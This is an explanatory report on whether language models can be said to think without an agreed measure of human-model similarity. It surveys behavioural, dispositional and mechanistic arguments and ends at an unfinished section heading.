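# Can we say whether language models think without a measure of how alike human and model cognition are?

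## The question and the argument behind it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people say that these systems think, understand or know things, but many others, including linguists and cognitive scientists, deny it. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the dispute as starkly polarised and point out that researchers have no agreed way to settle it.

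In this report, cognition means the inner processes by which a system takes in, keeps and uses information to judge, infer and act. What else the word requires is part of the dispute. An ascription is a claim that a system has a cognitive capacity, and a denial is a claim that it lacks one. Whether a model is conscious is a separate question.

One doubt applies to ascription and denial alike. Nobody has an agreed number for how similar the inner workings of a human and a model are, and without one it may seem that neither camp can know it is right. Written out in steps, the doubt becomes this argument:

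1. To say that a model cognises is to say that its inner processes are sufficiently like human ones.
2. Only a quantitative measure with a threshold can show that the likeness is sufficient, or rule it out.
3. There is no agreed measure.
4. So neither the ascription nor the denial is warranted.

A similarity measure is a rule that compares two systems' inner states or outputs and gives a single score for how alike they are. The threshold is the score above which a model would count as enough like a human for us to say that it thinks.

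Premise 3 means that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use, which inner states to apply it to, or what score would be high enough. They do have measures. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, mention one well-known method, representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists devised for recordings of brain activity and others later applied to artificial networks. The lack of agreement leaves a small gap in the argument, since a measure could be correct before anyone agreed on it. A defender has to add that nobody can tell the correct measure from its rivals until there is agreement.

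People who think behaviour is enough to support the claim can avoid the conclusion in two ways. The first is to reject premise 1 and treat cognition as a matter of what a system can do, which makes likeness to humans irrelevant. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) lean towards this approach in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. Like Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines can think, they want the discussion to stay with what can be observed. The second way is to accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, because a broad enough match in behaviour is good evidence of an internal match. Most of us attribute thought to other people on roughly that basis, without any measurement.

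Those who deny cognition because of known differences usually keep premise 1 and reject premise 2. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* grants that models often match human answers, but "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". If the difference really is that large, we can see it without measuring it, and a score would add nothing.

Premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that only a measure can show that human and model cognition are sufficiently alike, and the second is that only a measure can show that they are not. People who rely on behavioural evidence dispute the first claim, while those who deny that language models think dispute the second. A person could consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

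Anyone who accepts all three premises has to suspend judgement, because they imply that we aren't yet justified in either saying or denying that language models think. People can also be undecided for other reasons. Hussain and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" on whether models have cognition and how much, yet they reject the view that cognition is human by definition, a view related to premise 1 but stricter.

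Premise 1 is still somewhat appealing, largely because of a thought experiment. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as any adult just by looking up good replies, which a large team has written in advance for everything a person might say. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the consensus among philosophers is that this machine, now known as Blockhead, would not be intelligent. This verdict rests on psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on both behaviour and the inner processing that produces it. But psychologism is weaker than premise 1. It requires only a suitable kind of processing, perhaps one that is flexible and efficient, and a process could be both without being much like ours.

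Keller and Eisenmann report that recent work on machine understanding distinguishes ability-based accounts from model-based ones. Under ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it behaves well enough across the relevant tasks. Model-based accounts also require satisfactory internal representations of the world. Neither kind uses the human brain as the standard, so a person can hold that a machine's internal workings matter and still reject premise 1.

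### What goes on inside a language model

The argument is about inner processes, which in a language model are operations on numbers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a numerical identifier. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The model then converts each identifier into a vector, a long list of numbers.

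These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, weighted by relevance, and a further step transforms the result. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but if "baseball" came earlier in the text, the animal features may disappear. Activations are the numbers the layers produce while the model processes a particular text, so they change with every text. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay fixed after training. A representation in a network is usually a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses for that information.

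At the top of the stack the model converts the final activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the whole process again.

The weights come from training. In pre-training, engineers have the network predict the next token across a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The product continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Later training adjusts it further with example conversations and with human rankings of its answers. Reasoning models also learn to write out a string of intermediate tokens before they respond. (Whether so simple a starting objective counts against cognition is a dispute of its own.)

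The representations and algorithms a language model uses to answer a question emerge in training, and researchers have to discover them afterwards. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, stress the contrast with older AI programs, whose rules programmers wrote by hand.

### Three levels at which two systems can be alike

"Sufficiently like" is incomplete until someone names the feature in which the two things are supposed to be alike. The standard way to do this in cognitive science comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. He held that one has to describe an information-processing system at three levels. The table applies these levels to adding up a grocery bill and to a language model.

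| Level | Question | Grocery bill | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Addition of the prices | Prediction of the next token, plus whatever later training rewards |
| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps? | Decimal digits with carrying, or binary numbers | Learned in training and mostly unknown |
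| Implementation | In what physical form? | Brain, pencil and paper, or the parts of a till | Artificial neurons and weights, run on computer chips |

Suppose a shopper adds up her bill on paper, starting from the right-hand column and carrying as she goes, and the till reaches the same total. The till may also work through decimal digits and carry, in which case the two share an algorithm and differ only in hardware. Or it may store the prices as binary numbers, in which case it solves the same problem using a different representation. A correct receipt fits both possibilities. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of the mechanism, the inner steps that produced the output.

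Mistakes are more informative than right answers. If the shopper forgets a carry, the total is out by 10 cents or a dollar, whereas a lost carry in a binary till might put it out by 16 or 32 cents. Behavioural evidence therefore includes, besides right answers, errors and response times, which psychologists have long used to work out how people think.

Likeness at one level is therefore a poor guide to likeness at another. Marr called the levels "nearly independent" in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper that had four levels instead of three. The loose connection between levels also affects what we know about people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now produce much of the behaviour that psychologists had taken as evidence for symbolic algorithms in the human mind, and that this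 weakens the evidence. Comparing human and model algorithms requires a description of both, and the description of the human ones is also incomplete.

Of Marr's levels, the argument from the missing measure has force only at the level of representations and algorithms. If "inner processes" included the hardware, we could deny that models think without any measure, because chips are plainly not neurons. If solving the same problem were enough, tests of behaviour would largely answer the question. Representations and algorithms are also what we know least about. Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand the chips well, can write down the matrix multiplications and chose the training objective themselves, but still cannot predict much of what the trained model does.

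Even with the level fixed, researchers disagree about what belongs to it. Circuits are groups of units in a network that together carry out some step. Keller and Eisenmann place the study of circuits at the algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues list it under implementation. Two people could therefore accept the same similarity score for two circuits but disagree about whether it measured a shared way of thinking or a shared implementation.

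### Three claims and what a score would do for each

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two popular statements, that language models think like humans and that they do not understand anything, as opposite errors. Both statements can be false, and the paper argues that both are. It says that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but lack a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state. In much of the dispute over machine thought, one person similarly attacks a claim that the other never made. The dispute involves at least three claims, and a similarity score would bear differently on each.

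The most modest claim is that a model has some cognition, of whatever kind. A high score for similarity to human cognition would support this claim since, as Hussain and colleagues put it, evidence of human-like cognition is by extension evidence of cognition in general. A low score would be much weaker evidence against it, because researchers ascribe cognition to many animals without requiring that the animals' inner states resemble a person's. To conclude that a model has no cognition because it is unlike us, one must already accept premise 1.

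The claim that a model has human-like cognition is stronger, and the score is directly relevant to it. If we replace "cognises" in premise 1 with "cognises as humans do", the premise becomes almost a truism. The argument from the missing measure therefore works best against people who say that models think the way we do, and against people who flatly deny it. Even with a measure, a model's score would mean very little without a human baseline, which is the score two people typically get against each other. A model that scores 0.55 against a person is nearly as close as another human would be if the baseline is 0.60, but much further off if the baseline is 0.95. Keller and Eisenmann also argue that cognitive capacity lies on a continuum and varies among people. If they are right, two researchers could agree on the measure, the score and the baseline and still disagree about how high a score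 counts as human-like.

The remaining claim is about one named capacity, such as theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In the classic test, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The task is to say where Maxi will look. To answer correctly for the right reason, a system has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is.

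An overall similarity score, high or low, is a crude way to judge whether language models think. A person who cannot recognise faces would surely still score very high on almost any general comparison with other people's brains. A crow's brain is very unlike a human one, but Keller and Eisenmann mention that researchers credit corvids, the family of crows and jays, with limited abilities resembling theory of mind.

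To find out whether a model has a named capacity, it is better to look for evidence of that capacity. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sort such evidence into three kinds, which they call similar but not identical to Marr's levels. Behavioural evidence is how the model answers the question about Maxi and variations of the story. A single failure does not necessarily show that the model lacks the capacity, because the wording or required format may have interfered, and a single success may come from a memorised test item. Representational evidence is whether the model's activations encode Maxi's belief separately from the real location. Researchers get mechanistic evidence by altering the encoded belief and checking whether the answer changes with it.

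The results differ a good deal between capacities. According to van Duijn and colleagues, evidence from inside language models is growing for world models, which are internal representations of things like the state of a game board, but such evidence is still sparse for theory of mind. A single number for the whole system would hide that difference.

A similarity score could still help if researchers restricted it to the states that matter for the capacity. For example, they might compare how human brain activity and model activations separate what Maxi believes from what is true. A high score would mean that the two systems arrange this information similarly. It would not establish that the model uses the information when it answers, because researchers can often decode information from a network's activations that plays no part in its output.

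## The case that behaviour is enough to make the claim

One way to do without the measure is to judge a model only by its behaviour. People who take this approach disagree about how behaviour relates to cognition. Some treat behaviour as evidence of cognition, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. Others think that a pattern of behaviour is most of what it means to have a mental state such as a belief. The difference matters because an objection to defining cognition by behaviour may do little to weaken behaviour as evidence of it.

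### Intelligence as the best explanation

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a case of the evidential kind in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February. They conclude that current language models have general intelligence, at least if individual humans have it. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, in an article for their university, explains that they look for breadth, from mathematics and language to practical reasoning and creative work, and for strong performance within each field. They require neither perfection nor a human-like architecture, so they reject premise 1 of the argument from the missing measure.

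Their method is the one we use with other people. In a passage that appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they write that "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", and that we infer it from behaviour instead. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Suppose a student proves a theorem at the board, answers questions about each step and then spots a mistake in the textbook's version. Memorisation could explain the proof and luck could explain how she found the mistake, but understanding explains everything she did.

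Johnson describes how the authors sort the evidence about models into tiers. The lowest is the level of the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and decide who is human. In a March 2025 test, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier, above it, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors say the leading models had already reached the expert tier. They don't require the superhuman tier, since few people would meet it either.

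No single tier is decisive, but together they make a stronger argument because a rival hypothesis has to explain all the results. The best-known rival is that models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on problems that are truly new. Chen and colleagues reply that a hypothesis revised after each success to predict failure just beyond it is "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This is a fair reply to sceptics who keep revising their predictions, but it doesn't answer those who object to how models produce their answers, because they never predicted that the models would fail.

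In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts this form of reasoning but rejects the result. He points out that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how the thing being judged came to exist. A shopper can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant, but she should stop trusting her glance if she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. Developers train language models to continue human text, and that alone explains why the output sounds human. The Turing-test tier therefore loses much of its value as evidence. The expert tier loses less, because training on human text explains why a model writes like a mathematician but does not by itself explain how it solves a new problem correctly.

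The authors also judge inner states by what a system can do. According to a reader who quotes them on Daily Nous, they answer the objection that language models lack a world model by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a model that correctly says where a marble ends up when someone turns over the cup has a world model of cups and marbles. Someone who thinks understanding requires a particular kind of representation will reject this standard, so the correct answer about the marble won't persuade them.

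### From "it answered" to "it knows"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, need no tiers of tests and reach a bolder conclusion. These two philosophers start from descriptions that any user might give. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers that the capital is Paris. From many observations like this one they move along a network of links between mental states:

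- A system that keeps giving right answers to many different questions about a subject has some knowledge of that subject.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything with intentions has goals, and anything that can choose actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

The conclusion of this chain of argument is that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. Chen and colleagues make a much weaker claim. They accept that current models do not form independent goals as humans do, but argue that intelligence does not require this.

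Cappelen and Dever treat the links as strong evidence and take no position on whether they are true by definition. They say explicitly that they are not functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. They can therefore accept that a machine could behave exactly as we do and have no mind.

Sceptics first dispute the starting observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that humans are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and if pressed they would put our accuracy well above 99%. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled a few people at most, and not for long. They add that we don't need a theory of language to find out whether someone speaks Mandarin, because we can ask Mandarin speakers to talk to them.

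People and refrigerators are easy cases, though, and judging them correctly doesn't show that we can judge hard ones. A cashier who has never mistaken a bus ticket for a banknote may still accept a good forgery. Language models are a hard case because they converse fluently, which is the sign of thought we rely on most, but lack the body and upbringing that have always come with it.

The word "answer" is also ambiguous. A pocket calculator reliably answers many kinds of arithmetic questions correctly, yet few people would say that it knows arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues use it as their example of something that lacks general intelligence. If answering means only producing the right output in response to a question, the calculator is a counterexample to the claim that answering implies knowing. If it means answering with understanding, then answering does imply knowing, but a sceptic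 will no longer agree that we can just see ChatGPT doing it.

In a partial reply, Cappelen and Dever say that anyone who accepts that a model answers correctly but denies that it knows anything makes its continued success an unexplained fluke. We can explain a calculator's answers completely, down to the circuit diagram, without mentioning knowledge. Nobody can yet do that for a language model's answers about geography, so saying "it knows geography" is a useful way to predict what the model will get right, though a better explanation could still replace it.

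Cappelen and Dever also warn against counting a model's poor performance as evidence that it lacks a capacity for language or thought, a mistake they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk away in the middle of a conversation, but we don't doubt that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be just as wrong to conclude that humans lack minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

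Taken literally, the warning is too strong. If a right answer makes it more probable that a system has a capacity, a wrong answer must make it less probable, because the probability before the test is the average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. How much a wrong answer counts depends on how often a capable system fails. Suppose a small child who knows the answer gives it 30% of the time, and a child who doesn't know it guesses it 1% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that the child knows by 30, while a wrong one multiplies them by about 0.7 (0.70 divided by 0.99). A language model's odd mistakes are similarly weak evidence that it lacks a capacity if we have reason to expect such mistakes from a system that has it. They are strong evidence if we would expect such a system to get the question right almost every time.

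### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, or tendencies to act, feel and reason in particular ways, rather than a hidden state that causes them. A woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste if he wears them. If she has these tendencies across a wide range of situations, she has the belief, whatever her brain is like. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Some structure in an extravert's brain presumably makes her outgoing, but a creature with a completely different brain and the same tendencies would also be an extravert.

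On this view premise 1 is simply wrong about belief, and a score for internal similarity would be beside the point. There is a complication, because Schwitzgebel's list of tendencies includes conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of the dungarees. A system without any consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. To talk about machines without settling that question he introduces "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk if one can manage it, which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model believes* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it

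- consistently outputs this when someone asks,
- often brings it in where it is relevant to another question,
- rarely outputs the opposite or claims not to know,
- draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps all this up until it meets evidence to the contrary.

These conditions are fairly demanding. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the manganese question in March 2025, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended up with cobalt. He concluded that models at that time did not generally meet the conditions, although they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. A purely behavioural standard can therefore give us grounds to deny that a model believes* something, as well as to say that it does. The answer can also vary by degree and by topic. One model can believe* a great deal about France and very little about the relative merits of eggs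 and waffles, on which Schwitzgebel also found a chatbot contradicting itself.

### Whether one belief predicts many answers

A few odd replies are weak evidence about a whole model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead used a large statistical test to check whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, predicts its answers to many different questions about the same case.

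The cases came from three domains. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players hide their roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it forecast the results of social science experiments. For each of nine models and each domain, Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases and asked 16 questions about each case. For three of the questions, the model had to say how likely something was, and for the other 13 it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

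Twelve of the decisions formed matched sets of three. One version instructed the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another offered a bet that would win 9 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In the remaining version, missing a sick patient cost nine times as much as screening a healthy one. If p is the probability of disease, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when

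p × r > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1)

For r = 9, the threshold is 10%, so an agent that cares only about expected points or expected cost should decide the same way in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder write z for the degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, and assume that it determines the chance of a "yes" to decision question j by a simple rule:

logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

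Here logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Together, α and β set how strong the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and a larger β makes the switch more abrupt. For example, with α = 2.2 and β = 1, the switch comes at z = 0.10. The rule must be simple for the test to work, because with a flexible enough rule a single number could encode any set of answers.

After estimating α and β from part of the data, the researchers estimated z for new cases from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also used the decisions to estimate z and predict the probability answers. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variance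 in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. For the best models, predictions remained accurate even in a domain or a version of the question that the researchers had left out when estimating the rule. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

These results are much better evidence of consistency than a handful of conversations would be. They give less support for stability, another of Schwitzgebel's conditions. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about a case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. So the belief, if it is one, may partly belong to a single run of the model. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model draws the right conclusions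 about other matters from what it believes.

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They also warn that models may produce this coherence by different means from humans. For example, a hospital program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease and recommend screening above any threshold the doctor types in. It would do very well in the kidney test, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks. The program couldn't follow a game of Werewolf or read a survey design, and a language model's coherence across such different material is harder to explain by a single built-in formula. But someone who already regards a language model as a very elaborate calculator can accept that without concluding that it thinks.

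### Different mechanisms with the same output

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to inferring intelligence from behaviour. Their objection is underdetermination, since very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite an experiment, published by Herrnstein and Loveland in 1964, in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds also sorted photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't imply that pigeons are capable of abstraction or of flexible reasoning beyond what they were trained to do.

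The experiment shows the risk of concluding too much from one narrow success, but it is a poor argument against behavioural evidence in general. One reason we think a pigeon's grasp of "person" falls short of ours is that pigeons do so little else with it, which is also a fact about behaviour. A pigeon that sorts unfamiliar photographs has learned something general about what people look like, so the experiment supports the modest claim that the bird has some cognition, but not the claim that it thinks as we do.

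Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and write that behavioural similarity alone "provides no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgement or reliable generalisation. Yet their main evidence about language models is behavioural. People and models often gave the same verdict when rating the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently withheld judgement while the models tended to give confident ratings. They took this difference in behaviour as a sign of a different process. If that inference is sound, closer behavioural tests can reveal differences in mechanism that a crude test misses.

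Block's lookup-table machine is meant to rule out even that possibility. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* considers systems that behave exactly alike and would also have behaved alike given different inputs. If one of them could still be unintelligent because of how it processes information, then intelligence cannot consist in behaviour, actual or potential. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that this conclusion follows, because he thinks the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him.

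A philosopher who defines belief by behaviour can also accept the odd result. Schwitzgebel mentions views on which even a thing made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted like a believer, though he remarks that such a thing is presumably impossible. The lookup table is impossible because of its size, which *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates for conversations of 100 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table needs an entry for each of the 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these word sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ entries would remain. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights may have memorised many passages, but it cannot contain a prepared reply to every conversation and has to compute most of its replies.

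Nobody could build the table, but Maudlin, in his comments on Daily Nous, thinks this doesn't matter. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large such a system has to be, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe. That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. His conceptual point is still sound, and it counts against their informal definition, which mentions only the tasks a system can do.

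The mere possibility of a lookup table does not weaken the inference from evidence, however. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with a man called Jones, whom we find standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but we already knew that evidence can mislead, so that possibility alone gives us no reason to be less confident that he did it. We would need some sign that the innocent explanation was true of Jones. Likewise, the lookup table would explain a model's conversation perfectly, but it isn't a serious explanation because no table large enough to do this exists.

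A more serious rival explanation is that a model combines memorised text with shortcuts that work on familiar problems. Such a system could exist, but it would fail on unfamiliar ones. Cappelen and Dever discuss a puzzle in which four people run a race, exactly two of them tie, and the task is to count the possible outcomes. There are 6 ways to choose the pair that ties and 3! = 6 ways to order the resulting three places, so the answer is 36. A model may have seen that answer in training. The same method gives 10 × 24 = 240 for five runners and 15 × 120 = 1,800 for six. The more such variations a model gets right, including newly invented ones, the less plausible it is that the model relies on memory.

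We can't tell from the answers which general method the model used. It could have applied the formula or gone through the possible outcomes and counted them. Asking it to show its working may not help, because, as Cappelen and Dever concede, the reasons a model writes down may have played no part in how it reached the answer. The more specific the conclusion, the more underdetermination weakens the inference from behaviour, but it does not defeat it. Wide and varied success is good evidence that a model has some general way of solving a class of problems, but much weaker evidence that it solves them as we do.

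Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside the model would settle the question either. They imagine a speaker whose brain has a module containing all the rules of grammar, but who usually builds sentences using shortcuts that the module occasionally corrects. A scan taken while she talks would find only the shortcuts. They think she is still following the rules, because the rules have shaped the shortcuts and set the standard for her sentences. If they are right, failing to find logical steps inside a language model would not prove that it doesn't reason. But this depends on what we mean by following a rule. Someone who takes it to mean carrying out the steps at that moment will say that she isn't following the rules.

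### The factual claims since early 2026

Both sides also relied on claims about what models could do at the time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described current systems as brittle, sensitive to how a prompt frames the task and inconsistent outside curated tests. Smolin and Wilder have since found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before saying yes when a decision was framed as a bet, but that this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Their result covers only single yes-or-no decisions. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described much of the human-like behaviour of language models as brittle, and pointed to a gap between what models say in text and what they do as agents. The criticism is therefore no longer true of every current model on every task, but it still holds as a general caution.

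Smolin and Wilder show that a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions. Their results don't affect the finding about overconfidence, because a model's decisions could be perfectly consistent with its stated probabilities even if those probabilities were far too confident.

The case for general intelligence relies partly on models passing the Turing test, and that claim has held up, since van Duijn and colleagues also report that current models can pass it. People have always disagreed more about what passing proves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall that people once credited a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, with passing, although it did so by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges.

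They also wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, meaning tasks with many dependent steps, and played down reports that models had solved some of the Erdős problems, a large collection of mathematical questions. Models have since become considerably better at long tasks and mathematics, so neither remark safely describes current systems. But their argument about the proofs did not depend on how many there were. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they argued that the proofs mostly reflect a rapid search through existing techniques and new combinations of them. Much human mathematics also combines existing techniques, so this description would have to be more precise to exclude cognition. Further proofs are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because both sides can accept that the proofs are correct and still disagree about how the model found them.

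## The case that known differences refute the claim

Some people who deny that language models think argue that we already know how a model produces its answers, and that this rules out thinking. They need no similarity score because they believe the difference between a person and a model is plain. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make this case in detail in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. (The first two also co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues in Nature.) The three argue that a language model forms no beliefs and only completes patterns, with an element of chance, and they support this with a mathematical description of how a model generates text and a stage-by-stage comparison with human judgement.

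### Text generation as a walk on a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with connections between them. Here the points are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and each connection has a probability of leading from one token to the next. The program picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the finished answer is the path of this random walk. Engineers can adjust how the program picks, for example by raising the "temperature", which makes it more likely to pick unlikely tokens. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that no such adjustment favours true statements over false ones.

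They infer from this that the apparent conclusion of a model's argument is only the place where the walk stopped. On this view, a model may keep returning to a claim without believing it, because the walk tends to stay among common phrases. They also argue that hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, are not malfunctions, since true and false sentences come from the same kind of draw. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but in their view it still only carries out the same walk.

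The description is right that the model draws each token from a set of probabilities, but it leaves out how the model arrives at them. If the connections between tokens had fixed strengths, "is" would lead to the same next words in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", and the model could not get both right. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that the probabilities depend on the whole changing context and on representations that the model builds over many layers. We can repair the description by making each point an entire context instead of a single token. There would then be far too many connections to store, as with Block's lookup table, so the network has to compute the probabilities as it goes. The repaired description leaves open whether that computation involves any thinking.

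The random-walk description is also too general to exclude thought. A novelist writes one word after another, and someone who knew enough about her could estimate the probability of each next word. Her novel would then be a random walk on a graph too. We wouldn't conclude that she has no beliefs, because the graph omits what happens in her head between words. Likewise, a model produces true and false sentences by the same final sampling step, but its activations may distinguish them before that step. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on the model's internals.

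People often shorten the argument to the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor". Hussain and colleagues reply that by this reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", because natural selection shaped us only to leave descendants. They accept that evolution and training differ, and that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a body of text. But a simple objective can produce a complicated system, which may acquire other aims along the way. According to some prominent theories, the brain also has a simple goal, such as predicting its own sensory input, and nobody takes these theories to show that people don't think. Later training also usually adds other objectives, such as getting checkable answers right. The reply shows that we can't infer from a simple objective that a system doesn't think, though it isn't evidence that models do.

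Others say that a model is "just a machine". If cognition is defined as something only humans can have, it follows that models lack it, but that conclusion comes from the definition rather than from any fact about machines. Hussain and colleagues point out that researchers who study animals made progress by extending concepts such as emotion and self-awareness beyond humans. They do not criticize people who name a specific capacity that models lack, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues try to name seven.

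### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a situation to reaching a verdict, and match each with a process in a language model. At every stage they find what they call an epistemological fault line, a point where the two processes diverge even if the results look alike.

| Fault line | In people | In language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
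|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Judgement starts from the senses, the body and contact with others | It starts from text |
| Parsing | Perception picks out objects, people and intentions | A tokeniser cuts a string into pieces |
| Experience | People draw on remembered events, an early grasp of physics and other minds, and learned concepts | Models draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values give judgement a direction | The computation has no aims of its own |
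| Causality | People reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Models rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | People monitor their uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Models have no such monitor and must always produce an output |
| Value | Judgements express commitments, and mistakes have consequences for the person | Judgements are predicted tokens, with nothing at stake |

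Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate grounding with a conversation in which someone says "say that again and see what happens". A person in the room hears the tone of voice, sees the speaker's face and recognises the threat. A model that receives only the transcript may treat the sentence as neutral. But the person has much more information than the model. A fair test would give both only the transcript, and some people would then miss the threat too. The researchers acknowledge that models have become better at recognising sarcasm and emotion in text, though they say that performance typically remains below human levels and is fragile.

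A tokeniser may cut "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", and it can mishandle the prefixes and suffixes that signal negation. The word can still be read correctly, because later layers combine the pieces and interpret them using the surrounding words. But tokenisation does sometimes cause trouble. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difficulty models have had in counting the r's in "strawberry". A model that receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct access to the letters. The paper compares this to a limitation of perception, which is little evidence about the model's ability to reason. A child who has only heard the word may know a good deal about strawberries and still be unable to count the r's.

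For the causality fault, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse when they had to reason about hypothetical or unfamiliar causal relationships. These results show how particular models behaved, and later models may do better. The researchers present the metacognition fault, by contrast, as a consequence of how models work. They say that models cannot track how reliable their own representations are, and that "I'm not sure" is merely a phrase a model has learned to produce.

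### How people and models judge news sources

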